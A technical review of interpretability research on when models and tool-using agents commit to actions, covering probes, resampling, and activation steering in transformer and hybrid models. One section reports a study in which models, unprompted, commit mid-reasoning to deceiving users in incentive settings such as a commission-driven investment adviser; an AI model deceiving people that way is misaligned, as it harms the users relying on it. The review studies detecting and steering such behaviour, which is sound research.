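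Probe training can also fail. When Han and colleagues moved their puzzles to a setup with a more elaborate probe, the probe for the next candidate did not train reliably in either of two models. They warn that such a failure is not evidence that the information is absent.

Resampling could show whether the dip reflects real indecision or a failure of the probe. An experimenter would stop each run at the 5% mark, sample many continuations and count how many call a tool. The indecision would be real if the counts had moved towards an even split, whereas counts as lopsided as those from the prompt alone would mean the probe had failed.

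### Commitment late in the reasoning

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used resampling to find the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving someone. They built five settings in which deception benefits the model: a card game with bluffing, a maze guide paid per instruction, an investment adviser on commission, a used-car seller and a job candidate negotiating an offer. They never told the model to deceive, and they used fixed rules to determine whether it did. For example, the adviser counts as deceiving if it recommends the product with the highest commission, which also has the lowest expected return and the highest volatility.

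They cut a reasoning trace after a given sentence k, sampled 50 continuations and computed the share that ended in deception, p(k). A sentence counts as a commitment to deceive if it raises this share by more than 30 percentage points:

p(k) − p(k − 1) > 0.3

With 50 samples, a jump of this size is about three standard errors. Because testing every sentence would have cost too much, a search procedure picked 14 or 15 cuts per trace and concentrated them where the share changed most. The results for deceptive traces were as follows:

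| Model | Traces with a commitment sentence | Mean position of the first one |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% of the reasoning |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

Human readers noticed the same sentences. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers 100 traces that stopped just before the commitment sentence, and most of the workers expected deception in 26.1% of them. When the traces included the sentence, that share rose to 78.7%.

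Their selection of cases favours late dates. They kept only starting situations from which the model had produced both an honest and a deceptive run, so a prompt that almost always led to deception would usually have dropped out. Each honest run also has a deceptive partner that began from identical activations, so no probe at the final prompt position could have told the two apart. Between 42% and 84% of the deceptive traces had no commitment sentence, and in those the share may have risen gradually or been high from the start. The labels are also imperfect, since any move off the shortest path in the maze counts as deceptive, even if the model merely made a mistake.

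In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for commitment on mathematics, logic and science questions by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and forcing the model to answer at once. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the jump, the models often held a different answer with confidence and then dropped it. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues also left out early commitments, because they discarded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning.

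The early and late dates are therefore compatible. Most prompts in tool-calling benchmarks strongly favour one action, and a probe can read which one before the model starts to reason. On prompts that favour no action so strongly, such as the price-list request that leads to a question in 70% of runs, something during decoding has to determine the action. The timing also depends on the model. Scalena and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B committed much later than Gemma 4, and on the tool-calling benchmarks its early readings agreed less with its last reading than the other model's did. In the deception settings, however, its commitment sentences came earliest on average among the four models.

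### Commitment over several steps

An agent that searches repeatedly may commit to a line of inquiry only after several tool results. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several documents. Each step consisted of a thought, a tool call and its result. At each step, they measured the average cosine similarity between the ten runs' activations at the last generated token, and compared it with how much the runs varied in their total number of steps.

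Questions with more similar activations at step 4 had less variable runs (r = −0.35), and this similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variability. The negative correlation was absent at steps 1 and 2. Mehta and Datta chose step 4 after scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, but the correlation survived a correction for that search. Two other models showed the same pattern on the same questions. At the main layer in Llama, the correlation was −0.57 for easy questions and almost zero for hard ones.

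Much of the activations' ability to predict variability seems to come from what the agents had read. Overlap in the text of the retrieved documents predicted variability better than the activations did (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations no longer improved the prediction significantly. Stable runs were also not correct more often, since similarity scores overlapped between questions the agent answered correctly and questions it consistently got wrong.

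If shared documents explain the convergence, much of the commitment at step 4 comes from text already in the prompt. But the agent retrieved those documents with search queries it wrote while decoding, so an intervention that changed the first query could alter the agent's commitment three steps later.

Mehta and Datta tried to produce commitment by instructing the agent at step 3 to commit to one strategy. This reduced variability by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length. Compared with the ordinary agent, the reduction was 15% and not significant after correction, and accuracy did not improve. The neutral text raised the similarity of activations from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the runs more stable, so similar activations do not by themselves amount to commitment.

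They also steered the model at step 4 on five questions, using a vector that pointed from questions with variable runs towards questions with stable, accurate ones. Variability fell on two questions, from 0.31 to 0.18 and from 0.27 to 0.12. On the other three it stayed the same or rose slightly, and the steering sometimes disrupted the reasoning. Five questions are too few to establish an effect in either direction. The vector may also have represented question difficulty, since a similarly constructed direction nearly coincided with the difference between easy and hard questions (cosine 0.95).

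### What the timing means for an intervention during decoding

A model's answer may change later even if a probe can read it before any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small transformers at the last prompt token on four kinds of yes-or-no question. On questions about anachronisms, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.988 in every model. But when they replaced the model's correct reasoning with misleading reasoning, more than half of its answers to those questions changed.

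Cox and colleagues then tested decode-only steering by adding the probe's direction only at tokens after the prompt. This flipped answers often, and more often than random vectors of the same length did. At high strengths, more of the responses had no readable answer. In a reasoning model that they tested separately, neither the probe's direction nor the random vectors flipped many answers. The results still show that decode-only steering can overturn an early answer in some transformers.

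Early commitment therefore makes intervening during decoding harder, but not futile. Prompts differ in how strong a preference they produce, so a vector that had no effect on prompts where the agent asks in 99% of runs may still have one on the price-list request. A monitor could also use an early reading to select the runs that need attention before the model has generated anything.

A late commitment leaves more time to intervene. An average trace from R1-Distill Qwen-7B has 43 sentences, so a commitment two thirds of the way through comes at about the 29th sentence, after some 400 words. Merrill and Srivastava steered this model for 50 tokens, starting just before the commitment sentence, and lowered the rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this reduction as a lower bound, because the model could still commit to deceiving after the steering stopped.

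However, they knew where the commitment sentence was, information a deployed system would not have. Their best predictors of such sentences reached an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.76 in settings not used in training. A developer would have to steer throughout the reasoning or accept many false alarms and misses.

Once the model has committed, changing its reasoning has much less effect. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the changes came after the commitment sentence, compared with 61% when they came in the reasoning up to that sentence.

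A well-timed intervention can also change a model's reasoning without changing its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one candidate in a puzzle, Han and colleagues replaced its activations with those from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. Each puzzle had a single correct answer, which may have made the model more likely to return to it. A choice between asking the user and searching the web may be easier to change.

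## Steering experiments on recurrent and hybrid models

In Yap's experiment on a hybrid model, steering the prompt changed the agent's behaviour more than steering its generated tokens did at the same strength. Steering the generated tokens also affected its behaviour once he had steered the prompt. Yap concluded that steering during decoding alone had "zero effect", which is a stronger claim than his tables support.

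### From pairs of prompts to a steering vector

Yap studied five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and risk calibration. Risk calibration covers trying new approaches, widening the scope of a task and tolerating uncertainty. He generated 1,520 pairs of prompts across the five traits, covering coding, research, communication and data analysis. In each pair, one prompt was meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it.

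He trained nine sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, from layer 6 to layer 35 and after both Gated DeltaNet and attention layers. He used 200 million tokens of chat and tool-use conversations as training data. Each autoencoder has 8,192 or 16,384 features and keeps only the strongest 64 to 128 at each token.

He then ran the model on both prompts of every pair, recorded the features at the last token, and scored how consistently each feature separated the two prompts:

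separation = (mean on "high" prompts − mean on "low" prompts) / (standard deviation of the difference within pairs)

For each trait, he used the autoencoder whose features had the highest average separation, ignoring the sign, and steered at that autoencoder's layer. He steered autonomy at layer 22, a Gated DeltaNet layer, and deference at layer 15, an attention layer.

Next, he fitted a linear probe that predicts 1 for a "high" prompt and 0 for a "low" one from the list of features z:

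prediction = w · z + b

Every feature also has a direction in the residual stream, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the original activations. The steering vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the probe's weight for that feature:

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Suppose the probe gave a weight of 0.3 to a feature for "decide for yourself" and −0.1 to a feature for "check with the user". The vector would then include 0.3 times the first feature's direction and −0.1 times the second's. These labels are invented, since Yap did not work out what his features represent. In the actual autonomy vector, 48 of the 16,384 features account for half of the squared length.

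The experimenter could have raised or lowered features inside the autoencoder instead of adding a vector to the residual stream. But the autoencoder sets all except the strongest features to zero, so boosting any other feature does nothing. The residual stream has no such threshold, so an experimenter can add a vector to it at any strength.

The probe for autonomy reached an R² of 0.865 on held-out pairs, meaning that it accounted for 86.5% of the variation in the labels. The labels came from the prompts, not from the model's later behavior, so the high R² shows that the probe could identify which kind of prompt the model had read. Testing whether the direction affects an agent's actions required running the agent.

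### Autonomy steering in 50 scenarios

Yap ran each of his 50 scenarios once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. He mainly measured how many questions the agent asked the user and how many other tool calls it made. Because he made 35 comparisons with the baseline, he required p < 0.0014 to call a result significant.

He reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of the pooled standard deviation. For example, all-positions steering at strength 2 raised the number of other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario. The standard deviations were 0.85 and 2.14, which pool to about 1.63, so d is 1.80/1.63, or about 1.1. (He gives 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43.)

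Without steering, the agent asked 52 questions and made 15 web searches across the 50 scenarios. It never ran code, read files, or wrote files. In 19 scenarios it called no tools. Questions made up 78% of its 67 tool calls, although the abstract describes this figure as the model asking for help 78% of the time.

With the autonomy vector at strength 2, the averages per scenario were as follows:

| Steering | Questions | d | Other tool calls | d | Scenarios without a tool call |
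|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | | 0.30 | | 38% |
| Decode-only | 0.74 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 38% |
| Prefill-only | 0.24 | −0.64 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 42% |
| All-positions | 0.12 | −0.76 | 2.10 | 1.01 | 30% |

All-positions steering shifted the agent from mostly asking questions to mostly acting. The steered agent's 111 tool calls included 6 questions and about 53 code runs. Prefill-only steering reduced questions almost as much but added only about half as many other calls, and that increase narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.002).

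The vector works within a narrow range of strengths. At strength 5, the agent stopped calling tools with prefill-only steering too. At strength 1, the agent asked more questions than without steering, averaging 1.52 per scenario with prefill-only steering and 1.46 with all-positions steering, but neither increase was significant. The share of scenarios without a tool call fell from 38% to 22% in both modes, so at low strength the vector may mainly have encouraged the agent to use tools, including the one for asking questions.

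### One tendency to act

Yap looked for five separate traits but found that all five vectors mostly shifted the agent between asking and acting, which he calls the agency axis. When applied at strength 2 and at all positions, each vector increased the share of runs without a question, with d between 0.52 and 1.29. No vector had its largest effect on the measure intended for its own trait. For instance, the autonomy vector had a slightly larger effect on the number of other tool calls (d = 1.00) than on the share of runs without a question (d = 0.94).

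The vectors differed more in which tools the agent turned to:

| Condition | Questions | Web searches | Code runs | File operations | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 67 |
| Autonomy, strength 2, all positions | 5% | 44% | 48% | 3% | 111 |
| Tool use, strength 3, all positions | 6% | 88% | 5% | under 1% | 213 |
| Deference, strength 2, prefill-only | 16% | 63% | 15% | 6% | 87 |

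A few extreme runs account for much of the tool-use total. Other tool calls rose from an average of 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario, yet d was only 0.39, so the counts must have varied enormously. The reported figures imply that at least one run contained more than 40 calls in its five turns. Because the agent sometimes searched excessively, the average is a poor guide to the typical run.

The persistence and risk vectors, two of the five, add little to the case for a shared axis. They produced the highest autonomy scores (both d = 1.29), but Yap classes them as failures because they suppressed questions without leading to other actions.

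The common pattern could also have a less interesting explanation. Most of the unsteered agent's calls were questions, so any large enough disturbance to the model would probably reduce them. Yap did not test this with random vectors of the same length, as Cox and colleagues did in their experiments on early answers. The explanation fits the persistence and risk vectors well but the autonomy vector badly, because disturbance alone is unlikely to make an agent start running code when it never had before.

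The five vectors point in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086. Yap concludes that different changes inside the model produce the same behaviour. He also warns that most of the vectors belong to different layers, so comparing their directions means little.

Adding the deference vector at strength 2 during prefill cut questions from 1.04 to 0.28 and raised other calls from 0.30 to 1.46, the opposite of what its name suggests. The vector may still have worked as intended, since an agent that takes "convert these prices" literally, as its prompts encouraged, might start converting without asking a question.

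Deference was also the only trait for which prefill-only steering outperformed all-positions steering, with d = 0.80 against 0.76 for other tool calls. Yap reads this as a sign that the model sets deference while it processes the prompt. The difference of 0.04 is far too small to support that reading, because each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.4. He also did not test the deference vector in decode-only mode.

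He reports only positive strengths, so his experiments don't show whether a negative strength would make an agent ask more questions, which a developer who wanted a more deferential agent would need. Questions did rise slightly at strength 1, but the vector was built to reduce them.

### The risk direction that predicted well

Yap considers the contrast between the risk-calibration and tool-use vectors his most informative result. Both come from the same autoencoder at layer 21. Their probes predicted the prompt labels about equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), and the vectors have similar lengths but are almost at right angles. The tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions. Yap reports that the risk vector only suppressed questions, and that even in its best condition 70% of scenarios had no tool call and the number of other calls did not rise. He infers that the model represents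 the risk direction but that it plays no part in producing the behaviour.

The general warning is sound, and it is supported by Cheng and colleagues, who found separate directions for needing a tool and calling one. But the argument that this particular direction is inert is weaker than the contrast suggests.

His figures are not fully consistent. In the table that compares all vectors on all measures, the risk vector at strength 2 has an effect of 0.26 on the number of other tool calls, while the text reports 0.00 at best for the same quantity. The table also shows an effect of 0.40 on the measure of risk itself, the share of calls that run code or write files. Neither effect would pass his corrected threshold, but with 50 runs per condition, that is not evidence of no effect. The risk measure also captures little of what the risk prompts were about, such as trying a novel approach or widening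 a task.

The failure may also come from converting the probe into a steering vector. A probe puts weight on whatever helps distinguish two sets of prompts, which the model may not use to choose an action. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that their detector's direction recognized harmful prompts well but did not control refusal when amplified, whereas the difference of means did. A plain difference of means between Yap's risk prompts might therefore still steer the agent.

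### How much the decode-only result rules out

Yap's claim of "zero effect" is based on two conditions, which applied the autonomy vector only during decoding, at strengths 1 and 2. He did not test the other four vectors this way. At strength 1, neither prefill-only nor all-positions steering reduced questions, so that condition can't show whether decode-only steering reduces them less than prefill steering does. For questions, the claim therefore depends on the 50 runs at strength 2.

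In those runs, the agent asked 37 questions instead of 52 and made 16 other calls instead of 15. The 29% drop in questions is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.359).

To see how large an effect the data leave open, one can attach a margin of error to d. With n runs in each of two groups and a small d, its standard error is approximately

√(2/n) = √(2/50) = 0.2,

so a 95% interval extends about 0.4 to either side:

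| Measure | d for decode-only steering at strength 2 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | −0.20 | −0.59 to 0.19 |
| Other tool calls | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.41 |

These results are compatible with a moderate effect on either measure. If decode-only steering had a true effect of 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time at the ordinary 5% level, and about one time in twenty at the corrected threshold. Yap acknowledges that 50 scenarios give too little power to detect medium effects, but he applies this caution to the persistence vector and not to the decode-only result.

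His data support a difference between the modes. At strength 2, decode-only steering left 0.50 more questions per scenario than prefill-only steering and produced 0.84 fewer other calls. He doesn't report how much the counts varied in these two conditions, but a rough estimate from the means and effect sizes puts the standard errors of the two differences at around 0.2 and 0.3. Steering the prompt therefore very probably changed the agent more than steering the generated tokens at the same strength, though the same strength setting doesn't guarantee the same force in both modes.

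All conditions used the same 50 scenarios, but the statistical test treated the conditions as unrelated groups. Comparing the existing runs scenario by scenario could give a more precise result, because it would remove the variation that comes from some scenarios leading to more questions than others. More baseline runs would also help, because every comparison uses the same 50. If those runs happened to contain unusually many questions, all the reported reductions are too large.

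Yap has released his code, autoencoders and vectors, so other researchers could repeat the experiment, but none appear to have published a replication. Anyone repeating it would have to record whether the software reprocesses the agent's history between turns.

### Steering generated tokens after steering the prompt

Comparing the tables' results for prefill-only and all-positions steering is a better test of whether steering during decoding matters. Both modes treat the prompt identically, so on the first turn the agent starts decoding with the same recurrent state and KV cache, and its first token has the same probabilities. Any later difference, apart from chance, must come from steering the generated tokens.

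At strength 2, the autonomy vector led to 58 other tool calls when applied only during prefill and 105 when applied at all positions. The difference is 0.94 calls per scenario, with a standard error of about 0.4. Yap's explanation, that the state formed in prefill "deterministically guides generation", implies that there should be no such difference.

The total counts add up several turns, and on later turns the two modes may also differ in how they treat the history. The share of scenarios without any tool call avoids most of this problem. In the usual agent loop, a run ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so a run without calls ended on its first response. These shares differed widely at higher strengths:

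| Vector and strength | Prefill-only | All-positions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, 1 | 22% | 22% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 42% | 30% |
| Autonomy, 3 | 72% | 36% |
| Tool use, 1 | 60% | 52% |
| Tool use, 2 | 84% | 58% |
| Tool use, 3 | 76% | 26% |
| Deference, 1 | 56% | 58% |
| Deference, 2 | 46% | 46% |
| Deference, 3 | 84% | 100% |

At strength 3, continuing to steer with the autonomy vector during decoding halved the share of runs without a tool call, a drop of 36 percentage points with a standard error of about 9. For the tool-use vector at the same strength, the drop was 50 points, also with a standard error of about 9. The deference vector showed no such benefit, and steering with it at all positions at strength 3 eliminated tool calls.

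Steering the generated tokens may have changed what the agent decided to do, or it may have preserved the agent's ability to write a valid tool call. Strongly steering only the prompt leaves the model with a heavily altered memory while it processes its own output normally. This mismatch could garble the call, and adding the vector to the output might remove the mismatch. Yap uses the share of runs without a call as a sign of incoherence. Counting malformed calls in the logs would show how much of the difference comes from broken formatting.

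Decode-only steering cannot change the agent's first token. If the agent opens a tool call with that token, the share should stay constant under decode-only steering, as it did at exactly 38%. The equal shares of 22% at strength 1 also fit this explanation, but the gaps at strength 3 fit only if many of the missing calls began and then failed. If the agents instead wrote a thought before each call, the constant 38% would be partly a coincidence.

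A further check would be whether the same 19 scenarios had no call in all three conditions, because the totals would also match if equal numbers of scenarios gained and lost a call.

### Recurrent state and KV cache

Yap attributes the tendency that prefill creates to the recurrent state, though he did not separate that state from the KV cache. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They studied Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model from the same family as Yap's with the same three-to-one pattern of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and Mamba layers side by side. They let the model process a context, then kept either the KV cache or the recurrent state and reset the other. The model then processed a question normally and answered it.

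The models with only the KV cache kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy when looking up a value in a short dictionary or finding an item in a list, while those with only the recurrent state scored zero. The result was reversed for instructions about how to answer. When the context said to answer only in a certain language, the models with only the recurrent state followed the instruction 70% to 80% as often as usual, and those with only the KV cache followed it about 1% of the time. The recurrent state also preserved a persona described in the context much better than the KV cache did.

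In one comparison, a model with only the KV cache could identify an instruction but did not follow it. The context said "Answer only in French." The model replied in English to a greeting, but correctly named French when asked which language it should use.

Resetting one memory creates a condition that never occurred in training, so some of these failures could be artefacts. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one ordinary context with the recurrent state from another. The two contexts contained different dictionaries and instructions to answer in different languages. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the KV cache's context in the language specified in the recurrent state's context.

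These results make Yap's attribution more plausible. Like an instruction to answer in French, "ask before you act" governs the manner of the whole response. If the model stores both kinds of instruction in the same way, the recurrent state would carry much of an agent's tendency to ask. But Afendulev and colleagues did not test tool calls, and an agent's choice also depends on details such as which tools it has and which commands need approval. In their tests, the recurrent state kept the gist of a context but lost the exact contents. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only the recurrent state wrongly reported that "sleep" had been on it. An agent relying only on this state might retain that the prompt was about seeking permission but not which commands required it.

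*DASC* (2026) also suggests that the KV cache stores exact details. In two other hybrid models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi-Linear, zeroing the recurrent layers' state lowered retrieval accuracy by at most one percentage point, while zeroing the KV cache lowered it from 100% to 0%. The experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the models' manner of answering changed.

According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the recurrent layers of a hybrid build the query that the attention layers use to search the stored keys. This fits the small losses after a reset if the recurrent layers can build that query from the tokens of the question itself. Steering the recurrent layers can therefore change what the model looks up in its KV cache, even if the cache stays the same.

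Where the tendency is stored does not determine whether later tokens can change it. Afendulev and colleagues intervened between the context and the question, and did not try to override the language instruction while the model was generating. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps updating its state during decoding. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes replacing single writes to the recurrent state in one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B with a learned approximation. In 89.5% of cases, the approximation disturbed the model's output less than deleting the write did, and deletion disturbed it less than a random replacement. This ranking would be unlikely to appear so often if single writes had no effect on what the model generates.

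Yap concludes from his account that monitoring prefill may reveal unusual behaviour better than monitoring generated tokens. His experiment doesn't test this, because it examines whether an added vector can change a choice, not whether a monitor can detect that choice. A monitor that reads the tool calls can see whether the agent asked a question or ran code, however early the model made that choice.

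### Steering in other recurrent models

Experiments on models without attention layers show that steering works when recurrence is the only memory, but none isolates the effect of steering during decoding in an agent. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8b and RWKV-v5 7b with transformers of similar size. Besides the state edits that turned a story French, they added difference-of-means vectors to the residual stream and measured how the models answered two-choice questions about seven behaviours. One was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change. A typical question asked whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang.

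Steering had moderate effects, changing the probability of the targeted answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for questions about survival instinct) and at most 0.2 in the comparable transformer (for questions about hallucination). It barely changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. The effects tended to be smaller in RWKV than in Llama 2, but more consistent across layers. Paulo and colleagues report results from the best layer for each behaviour, which makes the effects look somewhat larger than they would be at a layer chosen in advance.

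They describe this form of steering as adding the vector at all token positions during generation. However, a two-choice test measures the probability of a single answer letter. Steering that began only after the model had generated its first token could not affect that letter, so the test gives no evidence about decode-only steering. Agreeing to a change in a multiple-choice question is also very different from stopping to ask before using a tool.

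In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) identified layer 20 of Mamba-130M as a bottleneck and selected activations there that respond strongly to how much each new token updates the recurrent state. They multiplied 435 groups of activations by 5 and another 155 by 2. Across seven models and six benchmarks, they report an average performance improvement of 8.27%.

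The figures for Mamba-130M are hard to reconcile. Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.32% across the six benchmarks and a largest improvement of 17.5%, but an average cannot exceed the largest value on the same scale. They report the largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But when they compared layers on IFEval, steering layer 20 left accuracy at the unsteered 72.5%, and steering the neighbouring layers lowered it. Even if the improvement is real, it concerns how well a model answers. They did not compare steering during prefill with steering during decoding, and they did not test agents.

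Refusal comes closer to deference, since a model that refuses also declines to act. Bosco and Srinivasan steered refusal in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2, as well as in transformers. A detector scores the prompt once, and if it classifies the prompt as harmful, the system adds a refusal vector throughout generation. Steering made jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal, less successful in all four types of model. But it did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of steering generated tokens.

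Their results do suggest a reason why a steering vector can fail in a recurrent model. The vector controlled refusal when they estimated it from a layer's fresh output, before the model added that output to the residual stream, but not when they estimated it from the accumulated residual stream. In a transformer, it made little difference whether they added a working vector at the layer's output or to the residual stream. The choice of where to estimate the vector cannot fully explain Yap's decode-only result, because he estimated his vectors from the residual stream and they worked in prefill. Their results do show that a weak effect may come from the vector rather than from when the experimenter adds it.

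*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a June 2026 preprint by Cao, Lou and colleagues, is relevant here only for its steering schedule. In their main experiments on Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, they steered the whole prompt and the next three decoding steps. An effect under this schedule could come entirely from steering the prompt.

The experiments cover different positions and different kinds of task:

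| Study | Models | Positions steered | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yap | Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | Prompt, generated tokens, or both | Agent with five tools |
| Paulo and colleagues | Mamba, RWKV-v5 | Residual stream throughout generation, or state once before the response | Two-choice questions, stories |
| Mohan and colleagues | Mamba and related models | No separation of prefill and decoding | Benchmarks |
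| Bosco and Srinivasan | Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6, Zamba2 | Whole generation after a flagged prompt | Harmful requests |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (4B, 9B, 27B) | Prompt and three decoding steps | Harmful requests |

Only Yap tested an agent that could choose between asking and acting, and only he steered the generated tokens but not the prompt. His 100 runs with one vector are therefore the only evidence on decode-only steering of tool choice in recurrent and hybrid models.

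## Experiments that steer tool calls in transformers

Researchers have steered tool calls in far more transformers than hybrids. Most of them steered at either the last token of the prompt or every token, so their results are only indirect evidence about decode-only steering. They targeted whether an agent calls a tool at all and which tool it calls. The price-list agent asks the user questions through a tool call, so a vector that makes it call more tools might make it ask more questions, run more searches, or both.

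### One changed verb

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* isolates the decision whether to call a tool by using pairs of prompts that differ in a single verb. Qwen3-8B calls a file-writing tool when a prompt begins "Save the function body in solve.py", but answers in text when the verb is "Explore". The researchers ran the model without reasoning, so the first generated token shows the decision, because a tool call opens with a special marker.

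They built 500 pairs from programming tasks, developed their method on 300 and tested it on the other 200. To find where the verb takes effect, they used activation patching:

1. Run the model on the "save" prompt and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
2. Run it on the "explore" prompt and, at the same layer and position, replace the residual stream with the recorded one.
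3. Let the remaining layers run normally and check whether the tool-call marker becomes the most probable first token.
4. Repeat this at other layers, both at the verb and at the final prompt position.

Replacing the residual stream worked at the verb in early layers and at the final prompt position in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, replacing it at the final prompt position alone produced a tool call on every held-out "explore" prompt.

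The researchers then averaged the difference between the two prompts at this layer and position over the 300 training pairs. Adding the resulting vector at the final prompt position raised the call rate on held-out "explore" prompts from 0% to 100%. Subtracting it from "save" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. Adding vectors fitted two layers earlier raised the rate on "explore" prompts to only 82%, and subtracting them lowered the rate on "save" prompts to only 46%.

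The perfect score partly reflects how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only pairs in which changing one word, the verb, was enough to change the model's action. In a separate control test, even a random vector of the same length produced tool calls on 18.7% of the "explore" prompts at layer 24.

### Longer conversations and other models

Conversations from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, are a harder test. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on conversations with a telephone company that were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, with 16 to 43 tools available. They applied the vector from the coding prompts, unchanged, at the final prompt position of the agent's next turn. Subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions in either direction.

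They repeated the whole procedure on six other models, each with its own vector:

| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls suppressed by a random vector | Text replies turned into calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
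| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

Random vectors never turned a text reply into a call in these conversations, but they sometimes prevented a call. This asymmetry makes sense because a call requires one particular token to rank highest, and many disturbances can prevent that. The asymmetry was much larger on a set of requests that implied a task without naming an action, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". At 1.5 times the normal strength, a random vector suppressed 73.8% of calls in Qwen3.5-9B. High suppression rates therefore need a random control more than high induction rates do.

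The two Qwen3.5 models are hybrids with the same pattern of layers as Yap's. In both, the researchers added the vector just before the last of 32 layers. That layer uses attention, so the edit didn't change anything the recurrent layers store, but it still redirected most of the calls. Any tendency in the recurrent state can influence the first token without determining it.

These figures measure only whether the next token opens a call. The researchers did not check whether the induced calls named a suitable tool or helped with the task. Decode-only steering starts one token too late to change any of the outcomes they counted. It might still cause an agent that starts with a text reply to make a call later in the same response, but they did not test this.

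### The scaffold's default to call

The evidence suggests that Qwen3-8B calls a tool by default when it has a task, and that some requests suppress this default. The average probability of a call was already 0.85 with neutral verbs such as "handle" or "consider", so a verb such as "save" isn't needed to prompt one. Verbs such as "explore" and "discuss" lowered the probability to 0.004.

To find the source of this default, the researchers removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability of a call again:

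| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Verb such as "explore" |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template alone | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The format template, which shows the model how to write a call, creates the default. The tool description makes the model more sensitive to the user's request. Greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call, even with the full scaffold.

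The effect of a verb also depends on the available tool. "Review" led to a tool call in 4% of cases when the agent could only write files, and in 100% when it could submit a review, so the vector does not represent a fixed class of verbs.

The researchers traced the suppression to features in the model's feed-forward layers, using a transcoder, a network that approximates a feed-forward layer's output as a sum of features. The strongest features on "explore" prompts pushed the residual stream away from a tool call, and one was associated with words such as "none" and "nothing". Silencing five of these features, out of 655,360 in total, raised the call rate on such prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, whereas the rate was 2.5% when five random features were silenced. The suppression must involve more than these five features, since most prompts still led to text instead of a call.

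This default also matters during decoding, because attention layers can still read the format template at every generated token. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the template after "save" than after "explore". When the researchers added the tool-call vector to an "explore" prompt, these heads supported the tool-call marker almost as strongly as they did after "save". The stored template had not changed, so steering a later generated token could in principle have a similar effect.

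### Steering both phases

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a similar direction without matched prompts. They ranked questions by the probability that the model would start a tool call, then took the difference between the mean activations of the top and bottom tenths at the last prompt token. They added this vector at every position.

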